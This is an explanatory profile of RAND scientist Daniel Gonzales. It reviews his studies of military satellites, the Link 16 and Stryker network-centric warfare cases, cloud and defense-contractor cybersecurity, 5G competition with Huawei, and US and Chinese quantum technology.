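# Daniel Gonzales of RAND: from military networks to AI chip controls

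## Who is Daniel Gonzales, and what does he do at RAND?

Daniel Gonzales is a physicist who assesses defense technology for the US government. He is a senior scientist at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work under contract to government departments, and a professor of policy analysis at its graduate school, the RAND School of Public Policy. He has a bachelor's degree in physics from Stanford University and a doctorate in theoretical physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his RAND staff page, *Daniel Gonzales*, as of July 2026. Since the early 1990s he has studied military satellites, aircraft data links, battlefield radios, defense contractors' computer networks, 5G and quantum technology. Most recently he has studied hardware that could control or locate the chips used for artificial intelligence. Throughout, he has mostly assessed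 whether a technology will work, what could go wrong with it, and what an enemy could do with it.

### RAND and its sponsors

RAND grew out of a military contract called Project RAND, which began in 1946 inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. The project became the foundation of an independent RAND two years later and was renamed Project AIR FORCE in 1976, according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE Annual Report* for fiscal 1996. Project AIR FORCE is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run research center that the US government funds for long-term work. RAND now runs four FFRDCs, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the military. Of the military centers, Project AIR FORCE serves the Air Force, the Arroyo Center serves the Army, and the National Defense Research Institute serves the Pentagon's central offices, the Joint Staff, the combatant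 commands, the Navy and the Marine Corps. The centers produce studies rather than equipment. Gonzales has worked for clients of all three military centers.

RAND's *Project AIR FORCE Annual Report* for fiscal 1993 says a government department needs such a center because some problems are too broad or too complex to put out to bid, and others can't be sharply defined in advance. Bidders may also have a conflict of interest, since a firm that sells radios has a stake in any study of radios. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* says a center must fully disclose its affairs to the agency that sponsors it.

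The 1993 report describes how a sponsor (the office that commissions and pays for a study) and RAND decided what to work on. Suggestions could come from anywhere in the Air Force or RAND. Over the year, the two sides weighed the Air Force's needs against the staff, data and methods RAND had available, and each September they settled on a research plan. A board of senior officers under the Air Force's Vice Chief of Staff then reviewed and approved it. About a fifth of the effort went to direct requests, some of which needed a quick reply. The whole program took just under 116 professional person-years and cost about $23.6 million.

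The money came through a single five-year contract. RAND argued that under this arrangement, a team would not lose its budget if officers disliked its findings. The Air Force still had to approve what the teams would study, so the contract protected their findings more than their choice of questions.

The National Defense Research Institute also works under a long-term contract. GovConWire's *RAND Receives 417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* describes one that ran to the end of 2025. The Pentagon committed no money at signing because it was an "indefinite-delivery" contract, which sets the terms first and lets offices place orders as questions come up.

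Once an office has ordered a study, RAND assembles a team for it. The division that runs the institute chooses from more than 1,000 researchers, including engineers, economists and political scientists, according to RAND's *About NSRD*. Most reports therefore have several authors, and their order matters. Of the eight selected works on Gonzales's staff page, he wrote one alone, is first author on three, and is second or third author on the other four. The quantum technology report has eleven authors, and one of the 5G reports has twelve. Readers can't safely treat a recommendation in such a report as one author's personal view, because it belongs to the whole team.

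The Air Force funded Gonzales's *The Changing Role of the U.S. Military in Space* (1999), but the report carries a notice that RAND's publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions or policies of its research sponsors."

### Satellites and air campaigns: the 1990s

RAND's public pages don't give the date Gonzales joined, but he was there by the end of September 1993. The earliest known mention of him at RAND is in its annual report for the fiscal year that ended that month. RAND lists him as the briefer on two studies for the Air Force and other defense audiences.

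He gave one of the briefings, "Whither Milstar?", alone. Milstar was the most expensive military communications satellite anyone had built, designed to keep working through a global nuclear war. With the Cold War over, the Pentagon was thinking of canceling it. Gonzales used US forces' communications in the 1991 Gulf War as a guide to their future needs, compared those needs with what Milstar could do, and examined the capabilities and technical risk of cheaper alternatives. In the other briefing, he and Leland Joe compared two aircraft that gather intelligence for commanders in the field, the Air Force's RC-135 Rivet Joint and the Navy's EP-3. They looked at what each could collect, process and pass on, worked out how many aircraft two simultaneous regional wars would require, and set out what the services would gain and lose by merging the fleets.

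His earliest known full-length report came three years later and was about command and control, a subject he returned to throughout much of his later career. Command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. In an air war, a large part of it is producing the Air Tasking Order, the document that assigns missions to flying units. Gonzales (1996), in *Evolution of the air campaign planning process*, examined how staffs produced that order and the software they used, the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System. He watched planners at work in exercises and reviewed how planning was done in the Gulf War. According to a fuller abstract reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books, changing the procedure as well as the software could cut the time needed to produce the order from 48 hours to 24. The time matters because an order that takes two days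 to write starts from two-day-old information about where the enemy is.

By then he was also working on space. In fiscal 1996 he gave a briefing on a case study of how Iran might use satellites belonging to others in a war with the United States. The team concluded that commercial and foreign systems could let an adversary strike US bases and equipment precisely, using conventional weapons guided by the Global Positioning System (GPS), and could reveal large concentrations of US troops and ships, removing the element of surprise. According to RAND, the audience included the Defense Department's space architect, a two-star general, and an official of the White House science office. For an analyst in his position, such a briefing may matter as much as the published report, which appeared three years later.

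Gonzales's second line of space work was on transatmospheric vehicles, or spaceplanes, which are reusable craft that might put a payload into orbit, or deliver one to a distant target, within minutes. NASA was developing reusable launchers for commercial use, and the Air Force wanted to know whether it could adapt them and at what price. *Proceedings of the RAND Project AIR FORCE Workshop on Transatmospheric Vehicles* (Gonzales, Eisman and colleagues, 1997) explains that spaceplanes were attractive because they could make launches much cheaper and, if crews could operate them more like aircraft than like rockets, much quicker. A companion volume, *Life cycle cost assessments for military transatmospheric vehicles* (Eisman and Gonzales, 1997), estimates their costs so that the Air Force could compare a spaceplane with other ways of striking distant targets.

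There is good evidence that the same Daniel Gonzales wrote these publications, though the name is common enough for authorship to need checking, and a roboticist with an MIT doctorate has a similar one. Library records list the 1996 report, the spaceplane cost study and the 1999 space report under one author heading. Timothy Bonds, a co-author of the 1997 workshop volume, was still publishing with Gonzales in 2022, on 5G.

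*The Changing Role of the U.S. Military in Space* is the fullest statement of Gonzales's thinking from this period. He is its only named author, although it summarizes a project that others also worked on. It starts from a shift in satellite ownership. The great majority of satellites were military during the Cold War, but Gonzales expected most to be commercial by the turn of the century. An adversary that couldn't build satellites could then rent them. Its troops could communicate through small mobile or even handheld satellite terminals, which are hard to find and bomb, and their signals would be hard to pick out of networks with many constantly changing paths.

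Gonzales distinguished between old and recent satellite images. By 2000, many foreign satellites would be able to show objects one to three meters across. An adversary could use an image several weeks old to target something fixed, such as an airfield. To find mobile forces, it would need images in near real time, which would require direct access to a satellite's downlink and equipment to process the data. Gonzales suggested that Iran might get satellite imagery by tapping Indian or Chinese downlinks.

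Estimates of the satellite capacity US forces would need to fight two regional wars in 2005 ranged from 2.5 to 20 gigabits per second. The top figure was about 100 times what they had used in the Gulf War. Gonzales wrote that analysis could not independently confirm these figures, but he thought there were reasons for demand to grow: more computers on the battlefield, more data sent from the United States to the theater, and deployments to places with few communications of their own. Satellites like Milstar resist jamming but are expensive and carry little traffic, while commercial satellites carry a lot but are easy to jam. He recommended a mix of jam-resistant and high-capacity military satellites, with commercial leases for surges in demand. He warned, however, that foreign part-owners could refuse service if they objected to US policy, and that there might be no spare capacity to rent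 in a crisis.

The rest of the report is about how the United States could deny an enemy the use of space while keeping its own, which the military calls space control. It starts with legal measures. A presidential directive allowed the government to restrict American imaging companies, but only if the secretaries of State, Commerce and Defense all agreed. Gonzales thought this would work in a major war but might well be too slow in a smaller crisis. Foreign governments could promise to hold back pictures, but Washington could not enforce such promises and would find them very hard to verify.

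Shooting satellites down had worse drawbacks. Debris could damage American and neutral satellites, and many likely targets would belong to multinational owners that the United States did not want to attack. He saw more promise in systems that would temporarily stop a satellite from working over one region, without damaging it. But he reported that the most promising options RAND had assessed worked against either communications satellites or imaging satellites, not both.

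### Two biographies

Gonzales's two public biographies, written well over a decade apart, both leave this decade out. The older one, *Dan Gonzales*, is on GlobalSecurity.org, a defense information site, beside an opinion piece he wrote about the 2015 theft of federal personnel records. The text itself must be older than that, since it describes reports of 2005 and 2007 as recent. It calls him a senior physical scientist and gives his field as command, control, communications and intelligence systems, along with information technology. The Air Force, which paid for all his known work of the 1990s, is not among the sponsors it lists. Those sponsors, with one that commissioned his best-known case studies and the one on his current page, wanted rather different things:

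- The Office of Force Transformation, a Pentagon office that promoted networked warfare in the early 2000s, wanted evidence on whether data networks made forces fight better. His studies of the Link 16 aircraft data link and of the Army's Stryker brigades came out of that.
- The Director of Defense Research and Engineering, then the Pentagon's senior technology official, wanted independent judgments of whether planned systems would work and at what risk. Gonzales assessed new networking signals for the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of software-based radios, and satellite links for recovering stranded personnel. He also helped the office to make the services' systems work with one another.
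- The Army wanted similar assessments of its own communications and information systems at a time when its need for bandwidth was growing fast.
- The Navy and other parts of the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked about the feasibility, performance and risk of systems under development.
- The Department of War, as the administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025, is the only sponsor that his current page names. It consults him on both technology and policy.

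The Online Books Page's *More about Daniel Gonzales*, a library list of his RAND books, covers some of the years between the two biographies and shows more varied work than either suggests. A 2013 report used a tool called EPIC to look for conflicts and gaps in Defense Department policies. In 2014 he and four colleagues published a volume on the development of advanced waveforms (the signal formats that radios use) by the Defense Department and industry, and on defense programs whose costs had more than once exceeded the limits at which the Pentagon must notify Congress. Another report that year examined the legal basis for using new sensors against drug smuggling along the US border. In 2016 he and three colleagues weighed the costs and benefits of proposed safety rules for California's oil refineries.

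The current RAND page lists him simply as a senior scientist. The description no longer mentions command and control, and his fields are now 5G and other advanced communications, electronic warfare, cybersecurity, quantum computing and sensing, directed energy, hypersonic technologies, and the supply chain and control of advanced microchips. Microchips are new, but some of the other fields overlap with his earlier work. Both versions of the description include communications, and jamming, a staple of electronic warfare, was already central to the 1999 report.

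A staff page like this is also partly an advertisement to sponsors, and Gonzales may not have published in every field it lists. None of the eight selected works is about directed energy or hypersonic weapons. He may well have advised on both, since RAND gives much of its advice to sponsors only in briefings and some of its research is classified, but an outsider can't tell from those eight titles what he concluded.

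## What did he find about the value of networks in combat?

Gonzales and his co-authors found good evidence that a data link made fighter pilots much more effective in mock combat, but they could not show as clearly that networks did the same for soldiers on the ground. Their three studies of the question, two published in 2005 and one in 2007, covered F-15 fighters, an Army brigade in an exercise and three Army units in northern Iraq. The studies were based on the idea of network-centric operations, that forces linked by data networks share information better, decide faster and so fight better.

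### The hypothesis and its measures

David Alberts and John Garstka, two of the idea's main proponents, described it in 2001 as a chain of causes. A well-networked force shares information better, which improves the information each person has and gives everyone a similar picture of where friends and enemies are. The military calls this shared situational awareness. It lets commanders decide faster and units coordinate without waiting for orders, which makes the force dramatically more effective.

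A force can win for many reasons, so a victory by a networked force is weak evidence that this chain is real. The Pentagon, with help from RAND and others, therefore developed a framework that divides the chain into smaller links, with measures for each. Analysts begin with the quality of the information that a force's own sensors collect and how well its members are connected. They then score how much of the information members can share, what each person ends up knowing and what the group knows in common. Next they assess awareness, understanding, decisions, coordination and, finally, mission success. If the hypothesis is right, a force that scores higher on one link should also score higher on the next.

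The framework contains hundreds of measures. Information quality alone has eight attributes, among them correctness, precision, relevance and timeliness.

Gonzales, John Hollywood, Gina Kingston and David Signori applied it to fighter combat in RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). The study was one of more than 15 in a program run by the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Net-Centric Case Studies Peer Through the Blue Screen of War*. The program also covered real combat and peacekeeping, and it aimed partly to learn which technologies troops did not need.

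The people testing the hypothesis were close to the people who had proposed it. Garstka worked for the sponsoring office and monitored the study, and the team thanked him for "significant personal contributions." Alberts, who worked at another Pentagon office that paid for the study, also contributed. Signori had been lead author of papers describing the framework. These ties are a reason to look closely at how the team reached its results, though they don't make the results wrong.

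### The Air Force's trial of Link 16

The team set out to explain a trial that the Air Force had run in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress. Air Force pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in mock air combat as part of their regular training. Some of the F-15s on the friendly, or Blue, side had only voice radio, while others also had Link 16, a jam-resistant data link that shares aircraft positions among all its users. The smallest engagements had two fighters on each side, and the largest had eight Blue fighters against 16 enemy, or Red, fighters. In every engagement, an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that watches the whole area, directed the Blue side. The Red side had only voice radio.

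By day, Blue fighters with only voice radio shot down 3.10 Red aircraft for each aircraft they lost. With Link 16, they shot down 8.11. At night, the figures were 3.62 and 9.40. Link 16 multiplied the kill ratio by about 2.6 both by day and at night.

This is the strongest evidence in the three studies. The two Blue groups had similar aircraft, radars, weapons and training, and the Red side's capability stayed the same, so the data link is the most likely cause of the difference. But Red had no data link, and the difference might have been smaller if it had had one.

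Supporters of network-centric warfare had already called the result "compelling evidence" for their hypothesis. But the kill ratios did not show how the data link had helped, and the sponsors asked Gonzales's team to find out.

### One engagement, step by step

The team worked through the opening of one example engagement, built from pilots' accounts and technical references. Four Blue fighters and an AWACS face four Red fighters. Two Blue fighters have two Red fighters on radar. The other two Red fighters are approaching fast from beyond the Blue fighters' radar range, and only the AWACS can detect them. The other two Blue pilots can't detect any enemy with their own sensors. All the Blue pilots need current tracks, which are reports of where each aircraft is and how it is moving.

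Only one person can speak at a time on a voice channel. Using an Air Force code, speakers can pass on about three track updates every ten seconds, but pilots told the team that they hear only about 70% of them correctly. That leaves 0.21 usable updates per second, which the report misprints at one point as 2.1. The team counted 17 tracks to share, since several aircraft may detect the same plane, and wanted an update on each every second. Voice radio supplies about 1.2% of that. Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots, each able to describe one track accurately, and every user in range receives them all. Its capacity is more than seven times what this engagement requires.

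The team then estimated the chance that a pilot had a current AWACS report on any given Red fighter. It assumed that the AWACS had half the airtime and spent two-thirds of that on Red aircraft. Over voice, the AWACS could therefore send 0.7 of a Red update every ten seconds (2.1 × ½ × ⅔). Spread over four Red fighters, that gives a chance of about 18% for each. Over Link 16, the AWACS could send almost 43 Red updates in one second, so the chance is 100%.

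Reports also lose value with age. A location report less than one second old scored 1.0, because a pilot can maneuver and aim by it. A report between one and ten seconds old scored 0.25, since it shows only roughly where to look. Anything older scored 0, because a fast jet would have moved too far. The team scored velocity the same way. Information about an aircraft's presence, and which side it was on, kept its full value for up to ten seconds.

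With Link 16, every Blue pilot knows, to within a second, the positions of all the Blue aircraft and of the two Red fighters on a Blue fighter's radar. The two distant Red fighters score only 0.25 for location because the AWACS radar takes ten seconds to complete a sweep, and a faster link doesn't make its detections more recent. The average location score for the four Red fighters is (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or 0.625. Their velocity score is the same, and they score 1.0 for detection and identification, so their average over the four measures is about 0.81. The Blue aircraft score 1.0 on every measure, which brings the overall score for each pilot's information to 0.91, compared with 0.40 for the voice-only group.

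The team produced similar scores for most of the chain:

| Link in the chain | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from each aircraft's own sensors | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Degree of networking | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Ability to share information | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Quality of each pilot's information | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Quality of shared information | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Each pilot's awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 |
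| Quality of decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Effectiveness | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Some of these gaps mean less than they seem to. The voice-only group's networking score is an average over five kinds of communication, including images and video, with a zero for every kind the group lacked, whether or not a fighter pilot would want it. The team based the awareness scores on the information scores, adding an allowance for memory by assuming a 50% chance that a pilot could still use a report after its ten seconds were up. The effectiveness scores are the trial's kill ratios, rescaled so that Link 16 scores 1.0 and voice-only scores 0.38 (3.10 ÷ 8.11), so they can't serve as a prediction of the trial's outcome.

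### What the pilots did with the information

The decision scores depend on what pilots told the team. With voice radio alone, they had to listen to a stream of spoken reports, turn each into a position and a direction, and guess where that aircraft would be next, all while flying in formation and watching their own radar. Link 16 put the same information on a cockpit display. Pilots said this gave them more time to think, and the team identified four tactics that they could then carry out better:

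- They could fight more engagements before running low on fuel, because they could quickly see the most efficient line of attack.
- A wingman could attack. In conventional practice, wingmen spent their time on defensive patrol in case an unseen enemy appeared. Using them as shooters in effect doubled the group's firepower.
- A pilot could use tracks from other aircraft to approach from the best position, before either side's fighter radar had detected the other.
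- Blue fighters could set ambushes. One would chase a Red fighter toward others that were waiting with their radars off or hiding in a canyon.

The team gave Link 16 a full score for decisions because it judged that pilots' awareness was good enough for all four tactics. It had no data on the decisions pilots made in the trial. It formally interviewed two pilots, one of whom had been a key participant, and discussed the findings with four more. It also could not estimate how much each tactic had added to the kill ratio. The explanation is well supported for the information that reached the cockpit, which the team could calculate from the known capacity of each system, but the rest relies on a few pilots' recollections.

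Gonzales and his co-authors call the analysis "not fully conclusive because of lack of data" in their introduction, but write in their conclusions that the hypothesis has been "validated". The first description fits the evidence better. They also count it as a strength of the framework that they could develop a credible "story" linking the equipment to the kill ratio while knowing little more than those two things. But they knew the result before they began, and an analyst in that position could probably tell a plausible story about many other improvements to an aircraft. A harder test would have been to predict the kill ratio from the scores, or to find a case where the information improved but the results did not.

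Some of the simplifications understated the value of Link 16. The model left out the mental effort of following voice reports and assumed that pilots combined them perfectly. It also assumed no radio jamming, which excluded one of the data link's advantages. The team recommended calculating the scores for many sizes and types of engagement, and collecting data on how pilots think and work together.

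### The Stryker brigade

Gonzales and a different group of colleagues tested the hypothesis on ground forces in their other 2005 study for the Office of Force Transformation. They studied the Stryker brigade, a new kind of Army unit with wheeled armored vehicles and a digital network. They compared one brigade's performance in a single exercise with that of light infantry brigades, whose soldiers fight mainly on foot.

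The team put the quality of the Stryker brigade's information at about 80%, against 10% for the light brigades. The Stryker brigade suffered about one casualty for each enemy casualty, while the light brigades suffered ten. Its commanders needed about three hours to reach a decision, compared with 48 hours for the light brigades according to the report's table, or 24 according to its text.

Gonzales and his coauthors warned that they could not separate the effect of the network from that of the vehicle. A Stryker brigade also had its own reconnaissance battalion, with three times as many scouts as a traditional brigade, four drones and new sensors, according to Government Executive's *Army's lightweight Stryker brigade to get tested in Iraq* (2003). Armor could account for much of the change in casualties. Information quality and decision time are more closely tied to the network, but extra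 scouts and drones would improve a commander's information even over old radios. Unlike the Air Force's trial, which changed one piece of equipment and kept the rest similar, this comparison changed nearly everything at once. A single exercise also gives little idea of how much of the result was luck.

The Army's experience in Iraq raised a different doubt. Analysts at its Center for Army Lessons Learned studied the first Stryker brigade to serve there. Their report, leaked in March 2005, found that the command systems in the brigade's vehicles had problems with speed, overheating, maintenance and working with other systems, according to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005).

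After an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, the brigade's leaders had also realized that its radios could not carry its data. They identified a "data gap" between the brigade's computers and the links to its battalions, the units just below brigade level. Before the brigade left for Iraq, its staff worked with Army communications specialists to develop a fast satellite network, as Route Fifty's *Satellite broadband is Stryker MVP* (2005) describes.

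The Army analysts were writing about equipment, not reviewing RAND's work, but their findings matter to it. The hypothesis begins with a robustly networked force, and this brigade's standard radios did not provide a robust network below its headquarters. The systems that the Army has issued to a unit are a poor measure of how well networked it is. Still, the brigade's leaders evidently thought a better network was worth having.

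Several years later, RAND researchers Bonds, Peters and colleagues (2012) recommended in *Army Network-Enabled Operations* that the Army do more to extend this part of its network to lower levels of command.

### Three units in northern Iraq

At the end of the Link 16 study, Gonzales and his co-authors had suggested trying their approach on stability operations, in which troops try to restore and maintain order. They expected these to be harder to analyze than air combat. There is no single number, like the kill ratio in an air battle, that shows whether a province is becoming more secure.

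*Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) took up that problem two years later. According to its library abstract, Gonzales and his colleagues compared three units that served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division had only limited digital communications. The other two units, the 3/2 and the 1/25, were Stryker brigades with full digital networks. The 3/2 was the brigade that had added satellite links before it deployed. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks gave the Stryker brigades better information and, if so, whether better information made them more effective.

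Gonzales and his coauthors concluded that leadership, training, and tactics and procedures were just as important as networking for improving effectiveness in stability operations, according to RAND's summary of the book. This is a more modest claim than the original hypothesis that networking would dramatically improve effectiveness. Networks could still help, but a commander could not count on one to improve results without good leaders and well-trained troops.

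Pilots in the Link 16 study had already said that how much they gained from better awareness depended on their training and on using common tactics. Training could not explain the difference between the two groups of pilots in the Air Force's trial, because both had been through much the same program. In Iraq, training could vary from unit to unit. Both Stryker brigades also had digital networks, so a difference between them would be more likely to come from something other than having a network.

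The three units served in the same area, so the terrain and local population were broadly the same, but they were there at different times, and the insurgency changed over those two years. A division is also much larger than a brigade, so the 101st had more troops to spread across the region. With only three units and so many differences between them, Gonzales and his coauthors could not determine how much of any improvement came from the network.

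## What did he conclude about cybersecurity, 5G and quantum technology?

Gonzales's combat studies examined how networks could help US forces. From 2015 he wrote more about how an enemy could attack networks, mostly civilian ones: commercial clouds, contractors' office computers and mobile phone systems. He and his co-authors concluded that outer defenses alone would not stop skilled intruders, and that the government should help small defense contractors pay for better protection. They wanted to keep sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, while letting US firms sell chips to other Chinese phone companies. They thought it was too early for export controls on quantum technology.

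### Data in a rented cloud

An organization that moves its data to a commercial cloud usually shares the provider's machines with other customers. The data's safety then depends on the provider's staff and the barriers between customers, as well as the organization's own precautions. In *Cloud-Trust*, Gonzales, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to estimate how well a particular cloud protects the data it holds. Gonzales is the first of five authors, and another, Zev Winkelman, later worked with him on RAND's AI chip paper.

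The model covers clouds that rent out virtual machines, which are software versions of whole computers. It deals with "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups, often working for governments, that break in quietly and stay. The team drew up a reference design for a cloud with a wide range of security controls. An analyst uses this design to describe a real or planned cloud, including which controls it has. Cloud-Trust then estimates how well the cloud keeps data confidential and unaltered, and how likely an intruder is to reach the most valuable data.

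The team compared four shared clouds with different sets of controls. An intruder had a high chance of reaching valuable data when controls were minimal. That chance fell substantially with "defense in depth", which places further barriers behind the first. This approach protects the stored files used to start virtual machines, since altering one could compromise every machine started from it. It also tightens control over administrators' access at both the provider and the customer, and makes it harder for an intruder to explore the network and find running machines.

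The Link 16 team could compare its scores with the results of the Air Force's trial, but analysts have no similar record of how often government hackers defeat a given set of cloud controls. The model's ranking of the designs is therefore more trustworthy than any single probability it produces, though a ranking may be all a customer needs to choose between clouds.

### Small defense contractors

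Much of the Pentagon's sensitive design work is on contractors' ordinary, unclassified networks. Gonzales, Harting and colleagues (2020) argued in *Unclassified and Secure* that these networks had given foreign intruders, especially China's, a way to get at that work. Gonzales is the first of the report's six authors. RAND paid for this study and for the main 5G report two years later with the independent research money in its defense contracts, so neither needed a sponsor to commission it.

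The information at risk is "controlled unclassified information", which the government wants protected even though it is not secret enough to classify. It includes technical designs and trade secrets. Some of it belongs to the government, but much of it belongs to the firms and exists only on their networks.

No official list of these firms exists, partly because contractors keep their suppliers' names confidential, so the team made its own estimate. It counted 63 firms that each earned more than $500 million a year from the Pentagon and assumed that defense firms have the same mix of sizes as US firms in general. That gave about 200 medium-sized firms and almost 72,000 small ones, with revenue under $100 million. The method is rough. It counts large firms by their Pentagon revenue but takes the mix of sizes from firms' total revenue, and the report lists Microsoft as a medium-sized contractor.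 But the team's argument depends only on nearly all contractors being small, which a better count would be unlikely to change.

Small US firms have 11 employees on average, so few of them can have a security team. Gonzales and colleagues judged that small contractors were probably weak at checking who was logging in, scanning for flaws, installing software fixes and responding to attacks. They considered weakness in responding to attacks especially serious because some intruders will always get through the outer defenses, and a firm then needs to find and remove them.

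Pentagon rules already required contractors to follow a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team's cost analysis indicated that small firms, and some medium-sized ones, could not afford to comply. The team also reported that no contractor had fully met the standard by July 2019, a sweeping claim it took from a report by Sera-Brynn, a cybersecurity assessment firm.

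The rules also assumed that sensitive information passes down from the main contractor, which can withhold it from a supplier with poor security. But many suppliers' businesses depend on their own trade secrets, which a main contractor can't protect this way. The Pentagon ran a voluntary service that shared warnings about threats, but using it required a Defense Department identity card that many firms' employees lacked.

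### The proposed protection program

The team proposed a voluntary exchange in which the Pentagon would buy security tools in bulk and give them to contractors free or at a large discount. In return, firms would secure their sensitive information and send data from the tools to a security operations center. Analysts there would watch for attacks on the whole industry and send back alerts and advice. Before firms sent the data, software supplied by the Pentagon would remove employees' personal details, correspondence and company secrets.

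The report gives two options for running the center. The Pentagon could run it and connect it directly to firms' networks, or it could pay vetted US security companies to run several centers, which would pass data to a Pentagon center that monitored the whole industry. The second option might cost more, but it would reduce the risk of a firm's private data reaching the government by accident. In both cases, the team wanted the center kept separate from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The team warned that if the FBI took the lead, employees could be investigated for unrelated matters, which might violate their constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

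The cheapest version might be a cloud reserved for defense contractors. Each firm would have its own isolated section and would keep no sensitive information on its premises. The provider would install security fixes to the underlying system, which small firms often do badly. Storing many contractors' data in one place would make the barriers that Gonzales had studied in Cloud-Trust very important.

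It was difficult to decide which firms qualified, because some small firms don't know that their products end up in weapons. The team suggested a contract clause requiring every firm to tell the Pentagon whether it held sensitive information and whether its immediate suppliers did. The Pentagon would then usually hear about a supplier from both the supplier and its customer, and no firm would have to reveal its supply chain to a competitor.

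Gonzales and colleagues addressed the objection that private firms should pay for their own security because they benefit from it. They replied that the police protect businesses from criminals, and that a small firm can't be expected to hold off a foreign government with far greater resources. This is a good argument for some public help, but it doesn't establish how much. The team left the program's cost to later work and accepted that the Pentagon could not afford to equip every contractor. It had also drawn on discussions with CrowdStrike, FireEye and other companies that sell such tools and would gain if the Pentagon bought the tools in bulk.

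The Pentagon was by then introducing a different remedy, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which GovCIO Media (2025) describes as a standard for evaluating and improving contractors' cybersecurity. The RAND team expected most small firms to struggle with its cost and intended its own program to help them comply. The Pentagon began writing CMMC into new contracts in November 2025, with a three-year phase-in. Contractors pay for the assessments and for meeting the underlying standard, according to the website Honest MOS. The rules in force in 2026 therefore require checks on firms' security but leave firms to pay most of the cost, which is the problem the 2020 report set out to solve.

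The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center offers contractors of all sizes free security services and threat analysis, according to its *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*. In its 2020 report, the RAND team criticized the Pentagon for having no comprehensive strategy for contractors' networks, and the Department of Defense has since adopted one for fiscal years 2024 to 2027. Both steps are in line with what the team wanted, though its report may not have caused them.

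### Chinese equipment in 5G networks

Gonzales was third of twelve authors of *America's 5G Era*, a 2021 paper on how the United States could gain a competitive advantage from 5G while protecting itself, as RAND lists it. He took the lead the following year. Gonzales, Brackup and colleagues (2022), in *Securing 5G*, a report with four authors, compared the positions of China and the United States in five parts of the industry:

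| Part of the industry | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Network equipment | Market advantage | Market disadvantage |
| Phones | Market advantage | Technology advantage |
| Phone operating systems | Technology disadvantage | Market and technology advantage |
| Chip design | Technology disadvantage | Market and technology advantage |
| Chip manufacturing | Technology disadvantage | Technology disadvantage |

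Network equipment worried the team most, because a company that supplies a mobile network is well placed to spy on its users. The report says China had used Huawei to collect government secrets and intellectual property around the world. It says Huawei was caught spying on the African Union, and it cites a US indictment accusing the company of stealing trade secrets. It also cites an assessment that Huawei could collect phone users' data on a large scale through its equipment in the Netherlands and Belgium, though this doesn't show that Huawei did so. An adversary that secretly controlled a 5G network, even briefly, might also disrupt the services that rely on it.

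The team also saw a commercial danger in Huawei's government subsidies, which allowed it to sell at discounts that Western companies could not match. The two largest suppliers of US 5G networks, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, had left the phone business and relied on network equipment for all their profits. If Huawei undercut them for long enough, the United States could lose the suppliers it trusted.

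The team's main recommendations were:

- The Commerce Department should keep Huawei on its blacklist, but also draw up conditions that the company could meet to get off it.
- US chip designers such as Qualcomm should be free to sell to other Chinese phone makers, provided these did not build networks and had no history of espionage.
- The government should help Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung to secure their supply chains, and should keep an eye on the finances of its main suppliers.
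- Regulators should give 5G more of the middle range of radio frequencies. Three of Gonzales's colleagues made a related point in RAND's *America's 5G Era* (2022), a companion paper, where they described the allocation of radio frequencies as a significant challenge for the United States.
- The patent office should compare Chinese and US patents with the technical standards for 5G, to see whether leadership in the field was shifting.
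- The government should support chip research and new chip factories in the United States.

The team argued that selling chips to Chinese companies kept US chip designers healthy and gave Beijing less reason to build its own advanced chip industry, though such sales may seem at odds with blacklisting Huawei. The team had a similar worry about Google's Android operating system. Losing access to Android hurt Huawei's phone sales but also gave the company a reason to develop a rival system, which other Chinese phone makers might one day adopt.

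Qualcomm's chips could still reach Huawei through other buyers, so the team suggested a technical safeguard. Qualcomm could build a small security circuit into each chip and program the chip to report what kind of device it was in when the device was first switched on. A report from a Huawei phone would show that the chip had been diverted. The team said only that this might be possible, and a determined buyer could try to block or fake the report. Gonzales later studied security features in AI chips, where smuggling creates much the same problem.

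The proposal to let Huawei back in is the least developed. Its conditions would prohibit espionage, theft of intellectual property and breaches of US sanctions, but the team left the details to future research. A promise not to spy is at least as hard to check as the promises about satellite pictures that Gonzales doubted in 1999.

The report described the US advantage over Huawei as "possibly short-term", and that was a sound judgment. In August 2023, Huawei launched a phone that reached 5G speeds with a processor made in a Chinese factory.

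Gonzales also co-wrote *Alternative Futures for Digital Infrastructure* (2023), as third of four authors. The paper goes beyond 5G to cover other digital infrastructure that the Defense Department may have to rely on.

### Quantum technology

Quantum devices use the behavior of matter and light at very small scales to compute, communicate or take measurements in ways that ordinary devices can't. Governments care about them partly because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. In 2022, Parker, Gonzales and colleagues set out to measure how strong the United States and China were in this field in *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*. Gonzales is the second of its eleven authors.

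The team devised measures of scientific research, government activity, private industry and technical achievement, and applied all of them to the United States and most to China. MeriTalk's *U.S. Must Keep Pace With China in Quantum Technologies* reports that the United States led in some areas of quantum technology and trailed China in others. US research was at or near the front in computing, communications and sensing. More than 1,500 US institutions had published over 10,000 papers in a decade, and output was growing by about 12% a year, according to passages quoted in Indian Defence Industries' *US Ahead of Everyone in Quantum Tech*.

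The widest gap was in private money. The team found $44 million of capital in Chinese quantum start-ups and $1.28 billion, about 29 times as much, in American ones, according to *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), a study by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Start-up capital is a poor guide to China's total effort, however, because it leaves out state laboratories. Counts of papers are also limited because they don't measure the quality of the research.

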